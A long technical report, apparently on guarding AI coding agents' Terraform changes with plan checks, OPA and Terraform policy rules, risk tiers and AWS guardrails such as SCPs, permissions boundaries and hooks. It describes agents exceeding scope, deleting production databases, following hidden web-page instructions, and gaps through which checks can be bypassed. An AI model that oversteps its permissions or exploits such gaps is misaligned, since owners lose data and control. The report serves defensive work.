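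Suppose the gate approves a saved plan on Friday that lengthens the shop's database backups from 7 days to 14. If another Terraform run changes the server on Saturday, the state's serial number rises and Terraform rejects Friday's plan as stale. But if a colleague instead raises the backup period to 30 days in the web console, the state doesn't change, because Terraform didn't make the edit. On Monday, Terraform accepts the plan and cuts the period from 30 days to 14, even though the reviewer had approved an increase from 7.

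The comparison can also reject a plan unnecessarily. *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that somebody may have changed only Terraform's records, for instance by bringing an existing resource under its management. Planning again fixes this. Terraform has no command for comparing two plans, but the same thread suggests saving both as text and comparing the files. If a pipeline did this, the approver could review only the differences.

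HCP Terraform discards a saved plan if the state changes before someone confirms it, and may discard one that has waited a few weeks. A few weeks is too long for production, where an owner might allow an hour. A shorter wait leaves less time for manual edits but can't rule them out. Some research prototypes also check the live infrastructure again just before they execute a change. Shortening the wait doesn't help if the state itself is wrong. If Grigorev had saved a plan after the old state file replaced the new one at DataTalks.Club, the plan's identifiers would have matched the old file's.

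### Values that Terraform does not know yet

In the shop's plan, the new database has no identifier yet, so `id` is missing from `after` and appears as `true` in `after_unknown`. The plan also contains `planned_values`, a simpler overview of the expected result that leaves out unknown values. A program reading only that overview can't distinguish a setting whose value isn't known yet from one that nobody has set.

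A rule that only looks for forbidden values will let an unknown one through, so a rule has to distinguish between permitted, forbidden and unknown values. Almost every new resource has some unknown values, so refusing all of them would block nearly everything new. A workable rule refuses an unknown value only in a setting that the policy protects.

Unknown values also come from data sources, which are configuration blocks that look up information without changing anything. Terraform normally reads them while planning. HashiCorp's *Query infrastructure data* explains that Terraform waits until the apply if the lookup depends on a value it can't predict, or on a managed resource due to change in the same plan. Everything that relies on the lookup is then unknown too.

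This matters most for permissions. Teams often use a data source to assemble the text of an AWS permission policy. If that policy refers to a storage bucket that the same plan will create, the policy's whole text may be missing from the plan. In that case, the gate can't check whether the policy grants administrator rights, so it should refuse the plan and tell the agent why. The agent can then propose only the bucket and add the permissions in a later run, when Terraform knows the values.

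### Effects outside the plan

A plan can identify software without showing what the software does. For a new server, it typically shows the identifier of a machine image, the ready-made disk from which the server starts. Some configurations specify the most recent image with a certain tag, so the server's contents can change without anyone editing the configuration. An owner can accept only images that are identified exactly and on an approved list, and have a separate process build and review them. That process should be outside the agent's control.

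Terraform can run commands through blocks called provisioners. The plan's JSON lists these under `configuration`, so a rule that checks only `resource_changes` will miss them. A fixed rule can detect a provisioner but can't determine what an arbitrary script will do, so the simplest policy is to refuse provisioners in agents' changes. If an agent edits a server's startup script, a person should read the script.

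A Terraform plan shows a database's settings, such as size, encryption and backup period, but not its tables or rows. Suppose the agent updates the shop's application to a version that reorganises the customer table on startup. The plan would show only the new version number, even if the reorganisation drops a column that the accounts department needs. A person should review changes like this, and can run the new version against a restored copy of the database before approving it.

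A plan also leaves out resources that are missing from the state. Yang and colleagues note that a Terraform plan cannot fully validate a change that involves resources created outside Terraform. For example, the shop's forgotten test server sits in the shop's network. If the agent tightened the network's firewall rules, the plan would show the new rules but not that they cut off the test server, which somebody may depend on. When people still create resources in an account by hand, changes to shared networks and permissions should go to a person who knows what else is there. The gate can handle more of these changes alone if only the pipeline can change the account.

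### Code that runs before the check

Planning runs provider plugins, and some data sources can run other programs too. HashiCorp's *Security model* says that both planning and applying can execute arbitrary code, with access to all the variables, configuration and state in the workspace. It concludes that, for security purposes, permission to plan is equivalent to permission to write, and that withholding write permission only guards against accidental runs.

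When an agent starts a plan-only run to get error messages, the run can't apply anything, but code that executes during the plan could still use any credentials it finds. Rules that read the plan are checked too late to prevent this. Marking a variable as sensitive hides it in the web interface but not from the code.

The owner should isolate the planning run, starting with the read-only planning role, which HashiCorp says some organisations already use. The run should also have network access only to the services it needs. Before it starts, a simple program can read the configuration files and refuse any provider or module not on the owner's list. The run can still read the state, so the owner should keep passwords out of it. Terraform's "ephemeral" values help because Terraform doesn't write them to the state or the plan.

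Proposals from people or agents the owner doesn't trust shouldn't trigger a plan. In HCP Terraform, opening a proposal in a connected repository starts a plan by default, before anybody has reviewed the code. HashiCorp recommends turning this off if untrusted users can open proposals.

The same document describes HCP Terraform's policy checks as "guardrails, not a security boundary" and says the product is not designed to withstand malicious attempts to get around them. Guardrails are often enough for an agent that misunderstands a request or does too much, because the mistake shows up in the plan. An agent following hostile instructions hidden in a web page may do harm without its plan ever passing the checks, so the owner has to rely on isolation and narrow cloud permissions to limit it.

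### What the 93% figure says about human review

This report has so far addressed several gaps by sending the change to a person, which only works if the person reads it. Ji and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which mentions it in one sentence without giving a sample size or period. A newer Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

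Neither figure is an error rate. With so many harmless prompts, somebody who read every one carefully might also approve 97% of them.

The newer post reports a more relevant experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own systems, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose database is at stake. Even so, the decline within a session suggests that repetition makes people less careful.

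Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. These are outlines of intended work, not Terraform plans, and users may reject them over taste rather than danger. But people evidently do push back when they are asked less often and about the whole task. Like an outline, a Terraform plan covers a whole change, but it can run to hundreds of lines of mostly routine detail. None of these figures measures how often reviewers catch a bad Terraform plan.

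Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the check. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. A team overwhelmed by Terraform approvals could similarly turn on automatic applies.

Anthropic's own safeguard is auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to block each action. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, but in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A fixed rule against deleting databases can't make that mistake, because it applies whether or not the user has agreed. Auto mode may be useful extra protection on a developer's laptop, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes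 to production infrastructure.

### Giving people less to read

The best way to protect a reviewer's attention is to request fewer reviews. If the rules fully cover a kind of change, such as adding a tag from an approved list, the pipeline can apply it without review. In the shop's plan, the reviewer would then need to check only the database change, and perhaps the server change because it involves a restart.

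A program can then write a short summary from the plan's own fields. For the shop, it might read:

Under this plan, Terraform will delete the database `aws_db_instance.shop` and create an empty one, because `storage_encrypted` changes from false to true. It will also add one tag and resize one server, which will restart.

The summary lists deletions first, wherever they appear in the plan, and names each deleted resource instead of just giving a count. The wording comes from a fixed template, because if the agent wrote the summary, the reviewer would be judging the change by the agent's description, as Grigorev did.

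The summary should appear beside the original request, because the most likely mistakes are in what the agent changed and how much. When Ji and colleagues gave agents the vaguest descriptions of a target, the agents went beyond the necessary scope in 87.0% of the runs in which they acted. A reviewer who sees "encrypt the test database" next to `aws_db_instance.shop` has a good chance of noticing the wrong target. The full plan should be one click away.

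Agents can also make smaller proposals. HashiCorp recommends splitting large configurations into smaller ones that a team can apply separately, which shortens each plan. An owner can also require every deletion to have its own plan. The shop's agent would then have to submit the tag and server size changes first, and the reviewer would next decide only whether to delete the database.

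## Writing rules that limit an agent's changes

Once the gate has a plan, it applies rules that determine which of the changes an agent may make. These rules are short programs, so they can have bugs, and some of the samples that vendors publish have them. The most dangerous bugs let through changes that the rule's author never thought of.

### From plan to verdict

A policy engine reads an input document, evaluates rules on it and returns a result. With Open Policy Agent (OPA), the document is usually the plan's JSON, and the rules are written in Rego, OPA's own language. A typical rule describes a violation and, if the input matches, adds a message to a set called `deny`. According to HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform*, HCP Terraform puts the plan under `input.plan` and facts about the run under `input.run`, then queries OPA for the contents of that set. If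 the set is empty, the plan passes. Rules can use the run facts to reject a destroy run, a run limited to chosen resources, or a run that skipped the refresh.

Each policy also has an enforcement level. A failure stops the run at the mandatory levels but only produces a warning at the advisory level.

Because an empty set means success, a broken rule looks the same as one that found nothing wrong. In Rego, an expression that refers to a missing value has no result, and Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* notes that this includes comparisons with `!=`. Suppose a rule rejects any database where `publicly_accessible != false`. If the setting isn't known when Terraform makes the plan, it is missing from the planned values. The comparison then has no result, the rule adds no message, and the database passes.

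A missing value in an error message can disable a rule. In an example from the same page, a rule correctly detects a forbidden location but produces nothing because its message, built with the `sprintf` function, includes a user name that is missing from the input. Open Policy Agent recommends a newer string syntax, `$"..."`, which prints `<undefined>` in place of the missing name. HashiCorp's sample rules still use `sprintf`.

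Sentinel, HashiCorp's older policy language, handles this more safely. HashiCorp's *Language* explains that a policy fails if its main rule has no defined result. A rule can still pass when one of its values is missing, because Sentinel treats "undefined or true" as true.

### Three policy languages

HashiCorp now has a third option, Terraform policy. HashiCorp's *Changelog* dates its public beta to 16 July 2026 and its general release to 27 October 2026. Teams write the rules in HCL, the language of Terraform configuration, so they don't have to learn a new language.

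| | OPA | Sentinel | Terraform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Rego | Sentinel | HCL |
| Runs in | any pipeline, or HCP Terraform | HashiCorp's platforms | HCP Terraform, with a local tool for tests |
| Levels in HCP Terraform | advisory, mandatory | advisory, soft mandatory, hard mandatory | advisory, mandatory overridable, mandatory |
| Checks | after the plan | after the plan | before downloads, after the plan, after the apply |

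OPA is the natural choice for a team that doesn't use HashiCorp's service. It is open source, and the same rules can work with both Terraform and OpenTofu because OpenTofu documents a JSON plan format that closely matches Terraform's. The free edition of HCP Terraform allows one policy set with up to five policies, according to HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform*. Paying customers can keep their policies in a version-controlled repository.

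HashiCorp's documentation is inconsistent about OPA's enforcement levels. *Compare policy frameworks* describes OPA as pass or fail only, but the policy settings page and *View policy enforcement results* both describe advisory and mandatory levels. The meaning of "mandatory" also varies by framework. A mandatory failure can be overridden in OPA but not in Terraform policy.

Terraform policy can block a provider or module before Terraform downloads it. OPA and Sentinel only start after planning has finished, by which point an agent's code may already have run. According to HashiCorp's *Policy enforcement for Stacks*, the early check doesn't yet cover Stacks, HCP Terraform's way of managing several environments as one unit.

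Two defaults could surprise an owner. HashiCorp's *resource_policy* states that a resource rule applies only to creations and updates unless its author specifies otherwise. A rule to protect the shop's database from deletion therefore needs an explicit `operations` line:

```hcl
resource_policy "aws_db_instance" "keep" {
  operations = ["delete"]
  enforce {
    condition     = false   # no deletion can ever pass
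    error_message = "Agents may not delete databases."
  }
}
```

The list of operations has no separate entry for a replacement, so the owner should test this rule on a saved plan that replaces a database.

The other default is that Terraform policy evaluates each rule when the values it needs become available. HashiCorp's *Terraform policy* explains that if a value is unknown until the apply, the rule runs after Terraform has made the change, and a team member then has to repair any violation. For example, a mandatory rule against public databases could report a public database only after Terraform has created it. HCP Terraform can run several policy frameworks on the same workspace, so an owner can add an OPA rule that rejects the plan while the value is still unknown.

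### Source files, plans and provider calls

An owner can check a change when the agent edits the configuration, after Terraform makes a plan, or when Terraform calls the cloud provider. The database encryption change in the shop's three-change plan shows how much the timing matters.

| Check on | What it can use | What it misses | Encryption change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | settings as the agent wrote them | existing resources and computed values | passes, since encryption is now on |
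| Plan | current and planned settings, and each action | unknown values, script contents, changes outside Terraform | fails, since Terraform would delete the database |
| Provider call | the actual request, from any tool | the rest of the plan and the reason for the request | can fail at the deletion request |

Source scanners are fast and need no cloud credentials. Scalr's *Blog Series*, from a company that sells a Terraform platform, says they also have large built-in libraries of rules. They are useful for quick feedback to an agent, although different scanners can give different results for the same file. But a scanner that reads only the new files would have flagged the old configuration and approved the dangerous edit.

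A check on the provider call covers tools other than Terraform, but it runs after Terraform has started making changes. If the check blocks the database deletion, Terraform may already have added the tag and enlarged the server, so somebody has to sort out a half-finished change. The plan is the best place for the main policy because the gate can reject the whole change before any of it is applied.

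### A policy for the shop's agent

The policy below is for a pipeline that runs OPA itself and builds one input document, with the plan under `plan` and a cost estimate under `cost`. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* tutorial suggests the same method for adding the user's name to the plan. The policy uses the syntax of OPA 1.0, released in December 2024, which env0, another platform vendor, describes as a breaking change. Many older examples, including HashiCorp's, use the previous syntax.

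In most of the rules, a helper defines what is acceptable, and a `deny` rule rejects everything else. If a value is missing, the helper has no result, so the gate rejects the plan.

```rego
package agent.gate

# Refuse a plan that is missing, failed or unfinished.
plan_ok if {
    input.plan.errored == false
    input.plan.complete == true
    input.plan.configuration.root_module
}
deny contains "plan is missing, failed or incomplete" if not plan_ok

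# Collect every planned change, skipping resources that stay the same.
unchanged(r) if r.change.actions == ["no-op"]
changes contains r if {
    some r in input.plan.resource_changes
    not unchanged(r)
}
```

Without the `plan_ok` rule, an empty input file could pass, because it contains no changes to object to.

**Allowed types and actions.** The next block lists the resource types the agent may change and what it may do to each.

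```rego
allowed := {
    "aws_vpc": [["update"]],                    # the network
    "aws_instance": [["create"], ["update"]],   # servers
    "aws_db_instance": [["update"]],            # databases
    "aws_cloudwatch_dashboard": [["create"], ["update"], ["delete"]],
}
permitted(r) if r.change.actions in allowed[r.type]

deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    not permitted(r)
    msg := $"{r.address}: {r.change.actions} is not on the allow-list"
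}
```

The rule compares the whole list of actions, so a replacement doesn't count as an update. It also rejects any data source that Terraform would read only during the apply, which is a sensible default because the lookup would otherwise run with the pipeline's write credentials.

The allow-list already prevents the agent from deleting a database. A separate rule still prevents this if someone later widens the list.

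```rego
data_stores := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_ebs_volume", "aws_s3_bucket"}

deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    r.type in data_stores
    "delete" in r.change.actions     # also matches replacements
    msg := $"{r.address}: the plan would delete stored data"
}

# Allow at most two deletions in one run.
deletions := count([r | some r in changes; "delete" in r.change.actions])
deny contains $"{deletions} deletions, but the limit is 2" if deletions > 2
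```

**Approved modules.** A module can contain other modules, so the rule searches the whole configuration with Rego's `walk` function.

```rego
# Use the full source address, fixed to one commit.
approved_modules := {"ADDRESS-OF-WEB-SERVER-MODULE?ref=4f1c9e2"}

approved(call) if call.resolved_source in approved_modules
approved(call) if call.source in approved_modules

deny contains msg if {
    walk(input.plan.configuration, [_, node])
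    some name, call in node.module_calls
    not approved(call)
    msg := $"module {name} is not approved"
}
```

The helper accepts either of two field names because HashiCorp documents the module's source address as `resolved_source`, while Terraform's output uses `source`. If neither field is present, the gate refuses the module. A team that wants every resource to come from a module can also refuse changes that have no `module_address`, which Terraform omits for resources outside modules.

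**Cost.** The shop allows a run to add at most $50 to the monthly bill. The pipeline's cost estimator supplies the estimated increase and the number of resources it could not price.

```rego
cost_ok if {
    is_number(input.cost.monthly_increase)
    input.cost.monthly_increase <= 50
    input.cost.unpriced == 0
}
deny contains "cost increase is over the limit or unknown" if not cost_ok
```

The rule needs to check that the cost estimate is a number because Rego ranks `null`, an empty value, below every number, so a missing estimate could otherwise count as cheap. It should also check for unpriced resources because HashiCorp warns that some resources have no price information or have unpredictable usage-based charges.

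This rule would not work in HCP Terraform because OPA can't access cost estimates there. The owner would need a Sentinel "policy check" instead. HashiCorp's *Announcing tfrun Import for Sentinel in Terraform Enterprise and Cloud* gives an example that lets a run continue automatically if it adds less than $500 a month and otherwise requires a person's approval. An older HashiCorp tutorial, *Control costs with policies*, notes that the service doesn't estimate costs for runs limited to chosen resources, which is another reason to refuse those runs.

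**Protected settings.** The last rule lists the values that the agent may give to important settings.

```rego
accepted := {"aws_db_instance": {
    "publicly_accessible": [false],
    "backup_retention_period": numbers.range(7, 35),   # days
}}
setting_ok(r, name, values) if r.change.after[name] in values
deleted(r) if r.change.actions == ["delete"]

deny contains msg if {
    some r in changes
    not deleted(r)                   # a deleted resource has no settings
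    some name, values in accepted[r.type]
    not setting_ok(r, name, values)
    msg := $"{r.address}: {name} is unknown or not allowed"
}
```

Unknown values are missing from `after`, so the gate rejects them without a special case. The rule would also stop an agent from cutting the backup period to zero days to save money. Checkov's *Create Custom Policy* shows a weaker rule for a source scanner. It requires only that a data warehouse's snapshot period not equal zero, so a period of one day would pass.

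Finally, the policy turns the set of violations into a single answer:

```rego
default allow := false
allow if count(deny) == 0
```

The pipeline should continue only if OPA returns `true` for `allow`. Styra's guide *Policy-based Infrastructure Guardrails with Terraform and OPA* instead uses a command that succeeds when a query for violations returns nothing. If the rule name in that query is misspelled, the query also returns nothing, so the pipeline would accept every plan.

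### The verdict on the three changes

Suppose the cost estimator reports that the larger server will add $30 a month. The shop's plan would then produce these results:

| Rule | Network tag | Larger server | Database encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list | pass | pass | **refuse**: replacement |
| Data stores | no effect | no effect | **refuse**: deletion |
| Protected settings | no effect | no effect | pass: private, 7 days of backups |

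The remaining rules apply to the plan as a whole, and the plan passes all of them. It is complete, uses no modules, costs less than the limit and contains only one deletion. Deleting a database counts the same as deleting a dashboard under the deletion cap, so the cap can't replace the data-store rule.

OPA returns two messages about `aws_db_instance.shop`, and `allow` is false. Terraform applies a saved plan as a unit, so the gate also blocks the tag and the larger server. After reading the messages, the agent can resubmit those two changes without the encryption edit, and they will pass. The owner can schedule the database migration separately.

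### Why an allow-list limits an agent better

The policy lists permitted changes because a list of forbidden ones, such as deleting a database or opening a port to the internet, would be hard to keep complete. The AWS provider has more than a thousand resource types, and new versions add more. Forgetting an entry in a ban list lets a harmful change through unnoticed, whereas the same mistake in an allow-list is discovered when somebody complains that a legitimate change was blocked.

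OPA's tutorial includes a policy that adds up points for each change in a plan. Deleting a server scores 10 points, for example, and deleting an auto-scaling group, which adds and removes servers as demand changes, scores 100. The policy authorises a plan that scores below 30 and doesn't change AWS's permission system, IAM.

But only servers and auto-scaling groups have points. The shop's three-change plan would score 1 for the larger server and nothing for the deleted database, so the policy would authorise it. The IAM check doesn't work either, because it looks for a resource type called exactly `aws_iam`, but the real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_role`.

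HashiCorp's sample rule for limiting databases to 128 GB has a similar gap. The rule checks creations, updates and unchanged resources, but not replacements, so a replacement database of any size would pass. It also refuses smaller databases, because it tests whether the size equals 128. These are teaching examples, probably not meant to be relied on in production. But agents and engineers often start from published samples, so an owner should test copied rules as carefully as new ones.

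An allow-list can block legitimate work. Barrak and colleagues found that many agent proposals create new infrastructure. Any proposal that uses a resource type new to the team will fail until somebody adds that type to the list. An agent might also respond to a refusal with an unhelpful workaround. If it may not create a storage bucket, it could save the shop's product images on the server's disk, where they would be lost when somebody replaced the server. The refusal message should therefore include an instruction to ask for the missing type to be added.

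To reduce refusals, the owner can build the first list from the pipeline's saved plans, which show the resource types and actions the team used in the last few months. Routine ones can go on the list. The owner can then run the policy at the advisory level for a few weeks and review the warnings. The policy blocks nothing during that time, so a person should still approve each apply.

A list of types and actions is also coarse. Permission to update a server covers its startup script and firewall groups as well as its size. For sensitive types, the policy should list the individual settings that an agent may change.

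### Matching the scrutiny to the consequence

A change can satisfy every rule and still deserve a person's attention. The change to a larger server passed, but it will briefly take the website offline. Spacelift, a Terraform platform, publishes a sample rule that sends every update and deletion to a person. With a busy agent, that would mean reviewing hundreds of tag changes, which would bring back the problem of people approving changes without reading them.

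He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose varying the treatment according to what could go wrong. Their system scores each proposed action with a weighted sum:

R = αB + βP + γD + δI + ηU

B is the number of resources and services the action affects, P is any increase in permissions, D is the sensitivity of the data, I is how hard the action is to reverse, and U is uncertainty about the evidence. Security engineers set the weights by replaying past incidents and comparing the results with experts' judgements. The score, the organisation's policy and any legal restrictions together determine which of six levels the action is assigned.

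| Level | Treatment | He and Yu's example | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | agent only reads | diagnostic query | checking the server's load |
| L1 | agent drafts, a person submits | restarting a batch of services | moving the database to an encrypted copy |
| L2 | fixed rules decide | restarting a service that stores no data | adding a tag |
| L3 | rules, evidence and a panel of automated validators | scaling or rolling back | enlarging the server |
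| L4 | the L3 checks and human signatures | firewall change or log export | opening a port |
| L5 | no autonomous execution | deleting audit logs | deleting the backups |

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 proposed actions that three engineers had labelled. It chose the same route as the engineers for 96.8% of them and handled 68.2% without a person. It admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%. The test ran on one workstation with simulated cloud services, so these figures are weak evidence of how the prototype would perform in a real production account. The paper doesn't report how many of the misrouted actions received too little scrutiny, which is the error an owner would worry about most.

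The weighted sum has a weakness that matters for databases. Deleting one small database affects few resources and adds no permissions, so low scores on those terms can offset a high score for irreversibility. He and Yu allow policy to override the score and send an action to a stricter route. A small team can do without the score and assign levels directly:

```rego
tag_fields := {"tags", "tags_all"}
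only_tags(r) if {
    r.change.actions == ["update"]
    before := object.remove(r.change.before, tag_fields)
    after := object.remove(r.change.after, tag_fields)
    before == after
}

default change_level(_) := 4         # anything not listed needs people
change_level(r) := 2 if only_tags(r)
change_level(r) := 3 if {
    r.type == "aws_instance"
    r.change.actions == ["update"]
    not only_tags(r)
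}
level := max({change_level(r) | some r in changes})
```

The plan takes the highest level of any change in it, so an agent can't lower the scrutiny of a risky change by bundling it with harmless ones. With the encryption edit removed, the shop's plan has a tag at L2 and a server at L3, so it goes to L3. Styra's *Rego Keyword* explains that a default gives a rule or function a value when nothing else does. The default for unlisted changes is essential because, without it, an unlisted change would drop out of the calculation and leave the plan at a lower level.

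The code uses only L2 to L4. L5 actions belong in the `deny` rules, and at L0 and L1 the agent submits nothing to production. After the DataTalks.Club deletion, Grigorev made it a rule that the agent drafts commands and he runs them, which amounts to L1.

He and Yu's validators for L3 changes can include AI models, so the decision to allow a change may depend partly on a learned model. A team that wants fixed verdicts could instead restrict L3 changes to quiet hours and require a recent backup. If it does use models as validators, they should be able to block changes that the rules accept but not approve changes that the rules refuse.

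### Limits across several runs

The shop's policy allows two deletions and a $50 cost increase per run. An agent that starts 20 runs in a day could delete 40 dashboards and add $1,000 to the monthly bill without breaking a rule. An agent that splits its work into small proposals, as reviewers prefer, will get around the limits without intending to.

Different kinds of change can also create a larger risk in combination. He and Yu describe an agent that opens a firewall, expands a role's permissions, rolls back a service and exports logs. Someone might approve each step during an outage, but together the steps could expose customer data. But their admission formula evaluates one action at a time and has no term for previously admitted actions.

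The simplest remedy is to limit the result instead of each change. A rule that allows ten servers in total applies no matter how many runs the agent takes to get there. Harness' *Built-in Policies* includes a similar rule that tests the total monthly cost of the proposed infrastructure. If the shop capped its total monthly bill at $400, 20 small increases could not take the estimate past that figure.

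The same approach works for dangerous combinations if the rule checks the whole configuration. Suppose one run opens the network to the internet and a later run moves the database into that network. The second plan lists the network as unchanged, so a rule that checks only the `changes` set would miss it. The plan's full `resource_changes` list includes unchanged resources, so a rule can use it to check the database and network together. People writing OPA or Sentinel rules have to match the two resources by hand, while Terraform policy has a function for finding related resources. None of these tools can check resources in another workspace's plan unless the owner supplies that information.

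A rule that limits deletions needs a running count of them, because the final configuration doesn't show what used to be there. Open Policy Agent (OPA) doesn't carry information over from earlier runs, so the count has to come from outside. OPA's *External Data* describes several ways to supply it, including bundles, which are packages of rules and data that OPA downloads. Bundles suit data that seldom changes, so they are a poor fit for a running count.

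Rego also has a function, `http.send`, that can query another service during evaluation. But Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* warns that policies must not use it to change external systems, and that OPA may reuse an earlier response. A policy therefore shouldn't increase the counter itself, and it could receive an old count if it looked the number up this way. It is safer for the pipeline to keep the record and put the current total in the input document:

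```rego
# Allow at most five deletions in seven days, including this run.
week_ok if {
    is_number(input.history.deletions_7d)
    input.history.deletions_7d + deletions <= 5
}
deny contains "weekly deletion limit reached or count missing" if not week_ok
```

If two runs start together and both read a total of three deletions, each could delete two more resources and still pass the policy check, bringing the total to seven. The pipeline can prevent this by allowing only one run at a time to read the total, evaluate the policy and reserve its deletions. It should keep the reservation if the apply fails partway, since Terraform may already have deleted some of the resources.

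The deletion count should cover the whole production account. If each agent or workspace had its own allowance, ten agents could delete ten times as much, and a new agent would start from zero. Agents also must not be able to write to the record.

A weekly limit will sometimes block legitimate work, such as retiring an old service with 30 resources. The owner can handle that as a single planned change, with one person reviewing the complete list of deletions, which is easier to judge than 15 separate runs with two deletions each.

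## Repeating the limits inside the cloud and the cluster

A rule in the pipeline can only block changes that reach the pipeline, and some of the deletions at DataTalks.Club and the one at PocketOS never did. But every call has to reach the cloud provider, whatever tool sends it, so an owner can repeat the most important limits there.

These limits also help when a change goes through the pipeline. If a plan rule has a bug, or code that runs during planning gets a credential, the provider can still refuse the call. The limits are a poor place for detailed rules because most of them apply to one request at a time. AWS's *Service control policy examples* describes the widest of them as "coarse-grained guardrails".

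### Ceilings over a whole account

A company can group its AWS accounts into an organisation and attach service control policies (SCPs) to them. AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explains that an SCP grants no permissions and only limits what users and roles in a member account can do. Both the SCP and the caller's own policies must allow an action. The limit applies even to administrators and the root user, the login that comes with each account and otherwise has full access to it.

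For the shop, an SCP could look like this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
      "rds:DeleteDBInstanceAutomatedBackup",
      "rds:DeleteDBSnapshot",
      "servicequotas:RequestServiceQuotaIncrease"
    ],
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {"ArnNotEquals": {
      "aws:PrincipalArn": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/emergency"
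    }}
  }]
}
```

Only the emergency role, not the pipeline's writing role, can now delete databases or their backups, or ask AWS for higher quotas. Some of these actions, such as deleting an automatic backup, would never appear in the shop's Terraform plan. An SCP can also limit reading, for example by denying access to stored passwords.

An SCP can't distinguish a deliberate clean-up from a deletion that is half of a replacement. It can test a setting's value only if AWS provides a condition key for that setting, so many rules about backup periods or firewall ports have to be checked at the plan level. It also doesn't affect commands sent to the database itself.

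SCPs don't apply to the management account, which runs the organisation, or to service-linked roles, which AWS services use to act on a customer's behalf. They also don't apply to users from outside the organisation who have access through a resource's own policy. A small company is most likely to overlook the management account exemption. If the shop started with one account and later created an organisation from it, that account became the management account, and the shop would have to move its production database to a member account before an SCP could protect it.

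The owner also exempts the emergency role by name. AWS supports such exceptions, but anyone who can change who may use that role can get around the limit. Another rule should therefore stop the pipeline and everyday users from editing the role.

AWS evaluates SCPs as part of its permission decision, so there is no separate checking program that could crash or time out. AWS refuses any action that no SCP allows, so in that sense SCPs fail closed. AWS warns that removing the default policy, which allows everything, without replacing it makes every action in the member accounts fail. But if an administrator turns off the SCP feature, AWS detaches all the policies, and turning it on again restores only the default one. An owner should check the attachments after any such change. AWS recommends trying a new SCP on a few accounts before attaching it to the whole organisation.

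Microsoft's and Google's equivalents work more like plan rules. Azure Policy checks the properties of the resource in a request, so it can refuse a public database no matter who requests it. Its `deny` effect can block creations and updates, and a separate effect, `denyAction`, can block deletions. Google's organisation policies also restrict a resource's configuration, while its IAM deny policies restrict who may take an action. Neither Azure Policy nor a Google organisation policy has access to the whole Terraform plan.

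Exemptions from these policies mostly apply to scopes such as a subscription, folder or project, rather than to people. An owner should find out who can grant them. Both services also have a mode that reports violations without blocking them, so a policy listed in the console may not be enforced.

### A ceiling on one identity

An owner with a single AWS account can instead use a permissions boundary, a policy attached to one user or role that caps what its other policies can grant. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a request made under an SCP, a boundary and an identity's own policy succeeds only if all three allow it.

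Boundaries are particularly useful when a pipeline creates new roles. Suppose the shop's agent writes configuration for a server and gives the server's role administrator rights. If the gate misses this, any program on that server can make changes that the pipeline itself isn't allowed to make. AWS's documentation gives an example of how to prevent this. An administrator lets a colleague create users only if each one has a particular boundary, and when the colleague forgets it, AWS refuses to create the user. A similar condition on the pipeline's writing role would limit the permissions of every role that Terraform creates.

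The condition is not enough by itself, so María also forbids Zhang from removing boundaries or editing the policies that define them. The boundary on new users needs as much thought as the one on Zhang, because in AWS's example he can create a user with access to storage that he can't open himself. An agent with the same powers could create an identity and use it to get access that the agent itself lacks.

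In AWS, an action that a boundary doesn't mention is implicitly denied, but some grants in a resource's own policy can bypass that denial. In AWS's example, a user can read a stored secret because the secret's policy names that user, although the boundary never mentions the secrets service. A grant to a role is still limited by the boundary, but a grant to a particular session of that role is not. An explicit `Deny` statement blocks all of these grants, so the boundary should deny database deletion by name rather than just leave it off the allowed list.

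A permissions boundary limits a role only if someone has attached it, so old roles without one are exempt. AWS evaluates boundaries, like SCPs, without calling an outside program.

### CloudFormation Hooks

Permission policies can only test the details that AWS makes available to them. A CloudFormation Hook can run the owner's code on a proposed resource just before CloudFormation creates, updates or deletes it. The code could check whether a recent backup exists, or check a value that was unknown when someone reviewed the change.

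Hooks can miss deletions, however. AWS's *CloudFormation Hooks concepts* states that the handler for deletions doesn't run when someone removes a resource from a template and updates the stack (the group of resources the template describes), or when CloudFormation deletes the old copy of a replaced resource. An agent editing a template is most likely to delete a database in one of these two ways. A hook can instead check the stack's template or its change set before the update begins, and the owner should test it with both kinds of deletion.

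Most Terraform users can't rely on hooks. Hooks check Terraform's changes only when they go through Amazon's Cloud Control API, a common interface to many AWS services, which Terraform uses through a separate provider called `awscc`. In an AWS demonstration, Terraform planned a storage bucket without versioning, and a hook refused it during the apply. The shop's database has the type `aws_db_instance`, which belongs to the ordinary AWS provider, so hooks would never run for it. AWS's concepts page lists deletions among the Cloud Control calls that hooks check, but AWS elsewhere describes checks only before creations and updates, which is another reason to test a deletion.

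A hook's settings determine whether it fails open. In `FAIL` mode a violation stops the operation, while in `WARN` mode the operation continues with a warning. AWS Fundamentals, a third-party reference site, lists `WARN` and `DISABLED` as the defaults for hooks written in AWS's Guard rule language, so a new one may enforce nothing. Each call has 30 seconds to finish, and CloudFormation marks the hook as failed after three retries. An owner can confirm that this failure stops a deployment by temporarily using a test function that takes a minute to respond.

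Hooks have no list of exempt people, but AWS lets an owner exclude stacks by name. Hooks also don't check calls made directly to a service, outside CloudFormation and Cloud Control.

### Admission control in Kubernetes

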